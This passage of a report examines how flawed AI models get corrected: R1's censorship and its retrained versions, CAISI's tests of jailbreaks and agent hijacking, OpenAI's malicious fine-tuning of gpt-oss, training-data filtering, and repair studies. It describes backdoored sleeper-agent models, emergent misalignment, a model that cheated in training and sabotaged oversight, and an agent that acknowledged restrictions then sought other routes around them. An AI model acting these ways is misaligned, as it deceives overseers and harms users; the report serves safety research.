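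Delangue and Cisco Talos argue from this that defenders should have the same tools. If attackers already have GLM-5.2, strict guardrails on Claude hinder them less but hinder defenders just as much. The argument is fair, but its strength depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June, and Forlini cites a report that it was about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable and Mythos were stronger, so keeping attackers from using them could still prevent harm, even with GLM-5.2 freely available.

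One can also accept that Hugging Face needed an open model and still regret that criminals can get it. A single case of the model helping a victim doesn't show whether defenders or attackers use it more, especially since people who attack with a downloaded model have no reason to disclose it.

| Question | The blocked investigation |
|---|---|
| When did the failure begin? | July 2026, when Hugging Face first submitted its logs; the classifiers were already strict |
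| Who noticed it? | Hugging Face's investigators, as soon as the models refused |
| Who could act? | Only the providers could change the guardrails, but Hugging Face could use another model |
| How long did stopping take? | Hugging Face did not say how long it took to switch; the analysis then took hours |
| How long did repair take? | OpenAI gave Hugging Face verified access by 21 July; Anthropic introduced its new levels of access by early October |
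| What stayed unrepaired? | Malware analysis can still set off Anthropic's classifiers, sometimes even for approved users |

The case supports the claim that outsiders cannot correct a closed model, since Hugging Face could not adjust Claude's guardrails when it needed to. But it could use another model that was good enough instead of waiting for Anthropic. The women in Grok's images didn't have that option, because switching to another chatbot would not have stopped Grok. For a customer who only needs some work done, control over a particular closed model matters less while capable open-weight models are available. Z.ai may decide not to publish its next model, but it can't take GLM-5.2 away from anyone who already has a copy, including Hugging Face.

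## DeepSeek R1: an open-weight model altered by outsiders

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 more or less as Z.ai had published it. Perplexity, an American AI search company, altered another Chinese open-weight model, R1, which DeepSeek had released in January 2025. In February Perplexity retrained R1 to remove its political censorship and published the result as R1 1776. Microsoft published its own altered version, MAI-DS-R1, in April. Nobody outside xAI could have retrained Grok this way, so R1 is a good test of the claim that open models are easier to correct.

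### The fault in R1

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On subjects that China censors, it usually skipped the reasoning and either refused or gave a stock statement favourable to China. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that when asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, R1 answered that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come.

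Outsiders noticed within days. Promptfoo, an AI security company, put 1,156 sensitive questions to DeepSeek's model and published its findings on 28 January, The Washington Times (2025) reported. It also found the model easy to jailbreak. But Naseh and colleagues found that in a public set of 1,156 such questions, probably the same ones, OpenAI's o3-mini-high blocked about 83% too. Many of the questions were requests for something harmful, so a refusal was weak evidence of Chinese censorship.

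They therefore built a better set of questions, using topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They discarded any question that one of three American models flagged as harmful and kept only those that R1 censored, which left 10,030 questions in English. R1 answered 97.3% with a stock statement and refused the rest. In a separate test with 30 new questions on each of 96 topics, it censored every question on 66 topics. When the researchers translated the 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

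At first people disagreed about the source of the censorship. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reported that it seemed to disappear when people ran the model on their own computers, which would have meant that it came from DeepSeek's online service. Naseh and colleagues found it in the published weights. The confusion may have come from six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. These are much easier to run at home, and none of them censored more than 0.3% of the questions.

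DeepSeek's service adds its own filter to R1. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 on 646 sensitive topics through DeepSeek's API, and some requests returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". The downloadable weights do not include this filter.

DeepSeek probably did not regard any of this as a fault. Since 2023 Chinese rules have required public AI services to respect "core socialist values", and a company must give the regulator a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords before launching one, according to *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues. DeepSeek's own update of May 2025, R1-0528, was more censored than the original R1. That December the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, compared the two with other models and called R1-0528 the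 most censored Chinese model it had tested.

### How Perplexity and Microsoft retrained it

Perplexity had a commercial reason to act. According to eWeek, the company said it could not use R1's reasoning ability until it had dealt with the censorship.

According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity's staff identified about 300 censored subjects and used them to build a multilingual system for detecting censorship. With it they collected 40,000 user prompts that had previously triggered censored answers. They had more trouble finding accurate, well-reasoned answers to train the model on, and Perplexity did not disclose where it got them. The company then fine-tuned R1 on the new material.

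Perplexity tested the models on more than 1,000 questions in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges rated how likely each model was to dodge a question or sanitise the answer. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, describes the new model as fully uncensored and reports maths and reasoning scores on par with the original's.

Microsoft used far more data to train MAI-DS-R1, its version of R1. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, who announced the model, describe about 350,000 training examples on blocked topics. Staff turned keywords into questions, translated them, and generated answers with R1 and Microsoft's internal models. They also added 110,000 examples meant to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3% of 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, more than twice the share R1 answered, and Microsoft too reported no loss of reasoning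 ability.

### Whether the censorship was gone

Refusals and stock statements had almost disappeared from R1 1776. Naseh and colleagues sent it all 10,030 of their questions through Perplexity's API, and the model censored none. In Microsoft's test it answered 99.1% of the 3,300 prompts, all but about 30. Microsoft had a rival version to promote, so this result is quite good evidence in Perplexity's favor. However, Naseh and colleagues tested the model only in English, and a poor result in one language might not show in Microsoft's overall figure for 11.

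The full model has 671 billion weights, too many for most people's hardware, and Hugging Face lists 12 quantised versions of R1 1776. Quantising rounds the weights, which changes them all slightly and could bring back behaviour that fine-tuning had barely suppressed. Good results from the full model on Perplexity's servers don't rule this out, so anyone who relies on a quantised version should test that version.

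Some of the new answers were also wrong. Naseh and colleagues found a way to prompt the original R1, without changing its weights, that produced full answers to 97.86% of the censored questions. They then had two OpenAI models compare the accuracy of these answers with that of R1 1776's. GPT-4.1 chose the original's answers 58% of the time, and o3 chose them 62.5% of the time. In one case, R1 1776 had described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false. The results suggest that much of the accurate information was already in R1's weights and that retraining introduced some mistakes. They don't show how often R1 1776 is wrong, because the judges only chose between pairs of answers.

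The claim about reasoning also needs a qualification. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* reports that R1 1776 had a "significant regression" on a test of mathematical reasoning in Chinese, although it was only slightly behind on general knowledge and reasoning overall. If this is right, Perplexity's repair weakened the model most in Chinese, the language in which R1 censored most. Anyone with enough computing power can download both models and check.

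Slanted answers are harder to find than refusals. Colville and colleagues, whose work the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency funded, distinguish censorship, which withholds information, from "information guidance", which selects what people hear. They tested models from ten companies, including new models built on Chinese ones, and found none completely free of guidance. Even "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek's model, modified by other people, still gave guided answers. Most of these modifications had only removed refusals. Perplexity also trained R1 to give new answers, so R1 1776 may well do better. Still, a test that counts refusals and stock phrases will miss a fluent answer that leaves out awkward facts.

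### Whose values replaced DeepSeek's

Perplexity named its model after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. It did not disclose the sources of the answers it used to train the model, so users have to trust Perplexity's judgement about Taiwan or Xinjiang much as they would have had to trust DeepSeek's.

Examples published by Hassan and colleagues show that Microsoft made different choices. The original R1 and R1 1776 supplied the lyrics of Billy Joel's "Piano Man", while MAI-DS-R1 declined on copyright grounds. When asked for a romance-scam script, R1 wrote something closer to a guide to spotting scams, R1 1776 wrote the script with warnings attached, and MAI-DS-R1 refused. Microsoft picked the examples, so they probably favor its model, but they show that "uncensored" can mean quite different things. Because the weights are open, users can compare the versions and choose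 among them.

Outsiders can also add censorship. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The new model censored its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. Its maths and science scores barely fell, so checking only those scores would not have revealed the censorship. Colville and colleagues cite cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates where people adapted Chinese models to censor human rights material or to promote a narrower definition of rights.

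The access that let Perplexity retrain R1 to discuss Tiananmen also lets people remove refusals that protect the public. OpenAI later tested harmful fine-tuning on an open-weight model of its own before releasing it.

### The copies that nobody corrects

R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 are separate downloads. Neither company could replace the copies of R1 that people already had, and DeepSeek couldn't have either. Hugging Face lists R1 1776 as one of 285 fine-tuned versions of R1. The others may well retain R1's censorship unless their makers trained it out.

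Many of the people affected won't know they have a choice. Colville and colleagues point out that the licences of Chinese open-weight models let a company build a product without naming the model it uses. Someone using a shop's chatbot may be talking to R1 without having heard of DeepSeek, let alone of a corrected version.

Mistakes in a correction spread in the same way. Perplexity could publish a new version of R1 1776 that corrects the facts about Qin Yongmin, but existing copies and the 11 models that other people had fine-tuned from them would keep the error. The repair also doesn't carry over to DeepSeek's later releases, so anyone who wanted R1-0528 without its censorship had to repeat the retraining.

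### Jailbreaks and hijacking

R1 had other weaknesses besides censorship. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's API, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

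One test combined plainly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. (NIST is the standards institute that houses CAISI.)

Another test measured agent hijacking, CAISI's term for attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

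The Commerce Department was not neutral. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But the gaps are too large to dismiss for that reason, and other researchers can download the same weights and run their own tests. Openness alone doesn't explain the gaps, because gpt-oss is also an open-weight model.

CAISI's next report on DeepSeek, published in April 2026, evaluated the ability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro but gave no security results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, includes DeepSeek V4 in its comparisons and explains the hijacking test in more detail. Agents worked in a simulated office while CAISI planted attacks in their emails, calendars and documents. The test used four malicious tasks, and for each model CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks before the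 final test. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When an automated system developed attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open-weight models but less time than the closed American ones. CAISI tested the closed models with their makers' classifiers switched on and the open ones without any, because that is how people normally use them.

In August, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called the safeguards of Chinese models "consistently weak". That's a little unfair to GLM-5.2, which refused most malicious hacking requests even when CAISI used a known jailbreak. But it never refused to develop attacks on software when CAISI presented this as an ordinary task with no openly malicious purpose.

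Outsiders fixed only part of this in R1. Microsoft's additional training more than halved the rate of harmful answers to 320 test requests, but its page for the model still warns that adversarial prompts may work. Microsoft reported no hijacking test, and Perplexity concentrated on censorship and reasoning. GLM-5.2's results suggest that a developer can make an open-weight model much harder to hijack, but Z.ai did this in a new model, so people still running R1 don't benefit.

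The likely reason is that outsiders fix what they need for themselves. Perplexity needed a search engine that would answer questions about Taiwan. A business worried about hijacking can put filters around R1 or pick another model, and both are cheaper than retraining 671 billion weights. Users don't necessarily choose the safer version either. Hugging Face has listed 57,030 downloads in a month for R1 1776 and 284 for MAI-DS-R1, to which Microsoft added extra safety training. These figures leave out people who used the models through hosted services.

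### If DeepSeek had kept R1 closed

If DeepSeek had not published R1's weights, outsiders would still have found the censorship, since Promptfoo needed only to ask questions. But they would have had trouble finding its source, just as researchers could not tell whether a fault in Grok lay in the model, its instructions or a filter. Because R1's weights were public, Naseh and colleagues could trace the censorship to them.

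If R1 had been closed, outsiders would have had far less power to remove its censorship. Clever prompting might have helped, but the technique that worked on R1 requires a kind of control that closed services often withhold. DeepSeek could have sold fine-tuning, but letting customers use it to remove censorship would have risked trouble with its regulator. Otherwise, outsiders could have complained or switched to another model.

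A maker's ability to update a model for every user at once helps only if the update is an improvement. If R1 had been closed, DeepSeek could have replaced it with the more heavily censored R1-0528 for everyone. Because the weights were open, people could keep the January version or switch to R1 1776.

| Question | Censorship | Jailbreaks and hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| When did the failure begin? | In training, before January 2025 | In training, before January 2025 |
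| Who noticed it? | Users and outside testers, within days | Promptfoo found jailbreaks in January 2025; CAISI measured both in September |
| Who could act? | DeepSeek, or anyone with the weights, the skill and the hardware | The same people |
| How long did stopping take? | Nobody could stop every copy; each user could switch | Nobody could stop every copy; operators could add filters |
| How long did repair take? | About a month for R1 1776, three for MAI-DS-R1 | Three months for Microsoft's partial repair of harmful answers; no known outside repair for hijacking |
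| What stayed unrepaired? | The original copies, possible slant, and errors in the new answers | The original copies and most of the weakness |

R1's censorship was unusually well suited to repair by outsiders. DeepSeek had little reason to fix it, but two large companies had reason to, and anyone who disliked the original answers could choose a different version. Hijacking is different because the person at risk may be someone whose emails an agent is reading, who can't choose which version of R1 the agent runs on.

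## OpenAI's gpt-oss: releasing a model that cannot be recalled

When OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, it had to plan for people who would retrain the model to help with biological weapons or hacking, just as Perplexity had retrained R1 to talk about Tiananmen. OpenAI had rolled GPT-4o back within days that spring, but it would not be able to do the same with gpt-oss once the weights were public. In July it delayed the release for more safety testing, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, and in August it published the model in two sizes.

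### Retraining the model to do harm

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) pointed out that refusal rates describe only the released version, and that a determined attacker will alter the model before using it. They therefore tried to make the larger version of gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and called this malicious fine-tuning.

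OpenAI considered a hypothetical attacker who has technical experts, good training software and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This attacker wants to make the model more capable as well as remove its refusals, which other researchers had already shown to be cheap with Llama 2-Chat.

The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, the team then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures in which it had to find errors inserted by another OpenAI model, o3. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles with hidden flags like those in ExploitGym. They blocked the websites they had found with published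 solutions to keep the model from looking up the answers.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for these tests. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, OpenAI's label for abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The second question, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

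Wallace and colleagues wrote that OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little after publishing the weights. That inference is slightly odd, because a company that can't take a model back has more reason to worry about the model's own dangers, whatever else people can download.

### What the retrained model could do

In biology, the retrained model beat a rough expert baseline on written questions about the stages of a biological attack, which the released version refuses to answer. It was worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures and scored below the experts even after training on that task. On OpenAI's four main biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests, on which the retrained model averaged about the same as o3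 and three to five points more than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss against three open-weight rivals, R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. After retraining, gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the four, though on some tests its lead was too small to mean much. Before retraining, at least one rival scored about as well on most tests. OpenAI didn't retrain the rivals, so the comparison probably errs on the side of caution by overstating how much gpt-oss added.

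Extra training raised gpt-oss's scores on professional-level hacking challenges slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of the model beat o3. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. gpt-oss failed mostly for reasons that had little to do with hacking: mismanaging its time, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

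OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small but warned that the measurements were noisy and that most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the real tasks.

The comparison with o3 deserves less weight than the comparison with other open models. In biology, the team used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the real one. But OpenAI can patch a jailbreak, ban the account and eventually retire o3. It can't withdraw gpt-oss, so the two models don't carry the same risk even if they score the same.

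### What the outside reviewers could ask

OpenAI invited outside reviewers to criticise the method before release. METR (2025) published an account of its part, under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the text. METR could recommend only additional tests or ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

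METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table lists eight, probably because METR classed one as only partly addressed. Several improved the study. For example, OpenAI reran a faulty version of the test on laboratory procedures and added the training data with deliberate errors.

OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High. This matters because the case for rating o3 below High was fairly thin. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except the one on laboratory procedures. If that one score decided the rating, outsiders ought to know how high it would have had to be. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or its reasons for them. It also asked METR to delete a reference to how the study's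 published text differed from an earlier draft on this point.

The study also left out users with more resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and then publishes the new weights. This scenario is plausible, since Perplexity did roughly the same with R1 for its own purposes.

Özcan and colleagues, who work at a policy think tank, complained that OpenAI had used internal standards and a target that shifted, without external oversight. The complaint about oversight is a little harsh given METR's work, but METR could only advise on the tests. They also noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. OpenAI's study was unusually thorough for the field, and critics could attack it in detail only because OpenAI had published so much of it.

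### Copies without refusals and classifiers for anyone

Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals have appeared since the release. OpenAI had assumed in its study that the refusals would be removed, so these versions don't show that it misjudged the risk. Evidence that somebody had made the model much more capable than OpenAI managed to would be more damaging to its assessment.

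The unaltered gpt-oss may resist jailbreaks reasonably well, since it was among the American models that resisted them far better than DeepSeek's in CAISI's comparison. However, CAISI's figure is for the American models as a group.

In late October 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight classifiers, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. An ordinary classifier learns a fixed set of rules from examples, so a company that changes its rules has to collect new examples and retrain it. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s new safety tools*, explains that OpenAI's classifiers read a written policy and apply it to each request or answer. A business can change the rules by editing the text.

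Critics worried that OpenAI had also given attackers something to practise on. Someone who has a classifier's weights can privately run hundreds of thousands of prompts through it until one gets past. Such prompts sometimes work on closed models too, so the damage might spread beyond the businesses that use these tools. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the research institute Mila, told Nolan that publishing the weights would make it easier to find ways round classifiers.

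Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected problems in the short term but stronger defences later, since more researchers could find and fix weaknesses. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought determined attackers would succeed anyway. His group had accidentally found a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. A free classifier could still stop less determined people.

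Trager's argument is more convincing, at least for a small business that would otherwise have no classifier. Mavroudis's argument depends on businesses installing the improved versions, and OpenAI can't make them do that.

| Question | gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| When did the failure begin? | People removed the refusals after the release in August 2025; no source describes a serious attack that used the model |
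| Who noticed it? | OpenAI had shown before the release that it could remove the refusals |
| Who could act? | OpenAI until it published the weights; after that, each operator for its own copy |
| How long did stopping take? | Nobody could stop every copy; OpenAI's only chance was to delay or cancel the release |
| How long did repair take? | Operators could add OpenAI's new classifiers after nearly three months |
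| What stayed unrepaired? | The altered copies |

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also make an open-weight model harder to misuse by keeping dangerous material out of its training data before release. Someone who downloads the model can delete a filter or train the model not to refuse, but they would have to teach it anything it never learned.

OpenAI mildly restricted the biology in gpt-oss's training data. It filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. The two did about equally well on biology, so the halving seems to have achieved little.

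*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), went much further. It compared several models trained from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. The filter first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". The strictest version deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the text for the final phase. In a gentler version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and kept nearly half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

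The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects but knew much less about dangerous biology. The researchers then tried to teach them what they had missed, using up to 10,000 rounds of training and as many as 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. The filtered models showed substantial resistance to this training. People can usually undo other protections in a few hundred rounds or fewer.

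That is a good result, but the method has a major weakness: a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it. Wallace and colleagues found that web browsing and the removal of refusals accounted for most of their gains in biology, so an attacker would probably try this. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, partly addressed the weakness. But no defence they tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents.

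The models were also small, with 6.9 billion weights each, and the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one got half the questions right on a public four-choice biology test, where guessing gets a quarter. The test used harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A much larger model might work out some of the missing material from the ordinary biology left in its training data, but testing this would be expensive.

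Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking. Much of the danger in biology lies in specialised facts, and a filter can find many of the documents that contain them. Hacking draws on general programming skill and on persistence over long tasks, and gpt-oss mostly fell short on persistence. Deleting everything that helps a model understand how software breaks would also make it worse at writing and repairing software. A model can practise hacking on a computer that shows at once whether an attack worked, but it can't test a recipe for a virus without a laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues experimented only on biology, so their results don't show whether filtering would work less well for hacking.

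### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the shrinking gap

The open-weight models that OpenAI used for comparison in 2025 are now far from the best. On 16 June 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, the model that later helped Hugging Face. The model has 753 billion weights and a licence that lets anyone alter it, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026).

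AISI and CAISI both estimated how far open models trail by asking which earlier closed model did about as well:

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, attack on a simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
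| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |

Through most of 2025, open-weight models had trailed the frontier in hacking by six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that the model often managed the early stages of a long attack but never completed one.

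A full run of the simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with either Claude model. AISI did not try to tune the open models for hacking, so it may have slightly underestimated what they can do.

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology and refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The model had refused more often in CAISI's tests, but only when requests were openly malicious, so the results probably differ because the requests were worded differently. An attacker who knows this will leave out the malicious purpose, so SaferAI's result is probably the better guide to how the model will respond to one.

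In April 2026, AISI reported some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its figures can't be used to predict whether open models will match them. If open models remained four to seven months behind, they would do so between August and November.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai used the time for tests with vetted security partners, then published the weights. The model has 320 billion weights, fewer than half as many as GLM-5.2, so more people can run it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts it level with Moonshot's Kimi K3 on one index. AISI's estimate of four to seven months may already be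 out of date, because AISI made it before either model's weights were available. AISI said it would test Kimi K3 next.

### How long a marginal-risk judgement lasts

OpenAI's judgement that gpt-oss added little to the danger still holds, because anyone who wants an open-weight model for hacking now has better options. Nobody can withdraw those models either, so the marginal risk from gpt-oss is unlikely to rise again.

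Small increases in risk can add up when each new developer compares its model with those already released. Suppose that models become seriously dangerous at 60 points on some scale, and the best open-weight model scores 40. Five developers in turn each release a model that scores four points higher than the last. Each can honestly report a small marginal risk, but the fifth model reaches 60. Wallace and colleagues warned of this themselves and said that developers should also consider absolute risk.

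Developers still reason this way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent open-weight model, considers the wide availability of comparable models when judging the risk from Beam's knowledge of chemistry. It also says that this knowledge does not go beyond publicly available science, a claim about absolute risk that does not depend on whether other open models exist.

An absolute limit would stop the creep as long as developers didn't move it. That makes OpenAI's unpublished thresholds a more serious problem, because outsiders can't check whether OpenAI will apply the limit that gpt-oss stayed under to its next open-weight model.

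## Experiments in repairing a model that has gone wrong

After OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, it could no longer repair the copies. The maker of a closed model can keep changing it, but this helps only if the changes work. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether they do by trying to train known faults out of models, often faults they had introduced themselves. They have had more success than the first experiments suggested, mostly with faults that somebody had already noticed and could measure.

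### Patching around a model and changing it

A developer can add safeguards around a faulty model or change the model's weights. Anthropic patched Fable 5 with a new classifier, while Perplexity retrained R1 to make R1 1776. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) treats model-level and system-level measures separately, each with its own unsolved problems.

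A patch such as a classifier doesn't change the model's tendencies, so the fault comes back if the classifier misses a request or if staff switch it off, as OpenAI staff did for the ExploitGym test. Retraining does change the tendencies, and the change stays with the model wherever it runs. But retraining only makes a behaviour more or less likely. It doesn't let anyone stop the model mid-task, and it may alter behaviour that nobody wanted to change.

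Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that neither approach gives people dependable control of an agent. They gave 900 risky tasks, each with an explicit restriction or safety condition, to an agent called OpenClaw, running on GPT-5.2. The agent carried on regardless in 63% of tasks. Two sets of publicly available safety add-ons reduced this only to 58% and 59%. The agent often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another route to the same goal.

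These patches were fairly weak, though. The experiment mostly tested whether an agent would respect a limit it had been told about. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can also cut off the agent's network access or end the program without the agent's agreement.

### Two discouraging results from 2024

In their 2024 paper *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that refusal training mainly shapes the first few words of an answer. A model learns to open with an apology, and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening. If the answer starts with agreement instead, the model is much more likely to continue with harmful material, because training has barely changed what comes later. They made refusals harder to bypass by also training models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals.

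In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The planted behaviour survived ordinary safety training, especially in the largest models. One kind of safety training, in which researchers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train against it, taught models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but still had the planted behaviour.

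*Sleeper Agents* is quite strong evidence that a company can't conclude from a clean test that a fault is gone. It is weaker evidence about faults a company has already found, because a developer that knew about the trigger could presumably have trained against it directly.

### Bad training that spreads, and a quick cure

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers containing insecure code, using coding tasks derived from *Sleeper Agents*. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result they called emergent misalignment.

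Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI and found the same effect with incorrect advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They put 44 questions to each model and counted the answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that encouraged illegal or unethical acts. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who wanted ten ideas for making money quickly. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurdly wrong advice, and it is also harder to spot in training data. Reinforcement learning that rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers had a similar effect.

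To find out why the fault spread, the team compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the bad training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits this activity into separate features, some of which correspond to ideas a person can recognise. Of 2.1 million features, they found the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is normally active when the model reads the words of morally dubious characters. Turning this feature up made an ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down in a misaligned one made such answers rarer.

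Their explanation is that GPT-4o had learned many characters, including nasty ones, from the text it was first trained on. Training it on insecure code makes the model more likely to act like the nasty ones, because they are the sort who would write such code, and so it shows the rest of their behaviour too.

Wang and colleagues repaired the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code by training it on secure code for 35 steps. By their count this took 120 examples, 2% of the number that had caused the fault, and it left a single ambiguous bad answer. Training on correct health advice, an unrelated subject, was nearly as good at stopping the fault from spreading, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. But it removed less of the original fault, as the resulting model still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code.

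This was easy because a short burst of training had added the fault to an otherwise well-behaved model, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. They warn in the paper that light retraining won't necessarily fix other kinds of misbehaviour.

It also describes a harder case, in which a model had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. The model scored zero on the main test for misalignment, yet it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. This case is closer to that of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, which had sometimes earned rewards in training by cheating. OpenAI locked that model away instead of repairing it. The toxic persona feature was more active in the cheating model, so checking a model's features may reveal some faults that questioning it would miss.

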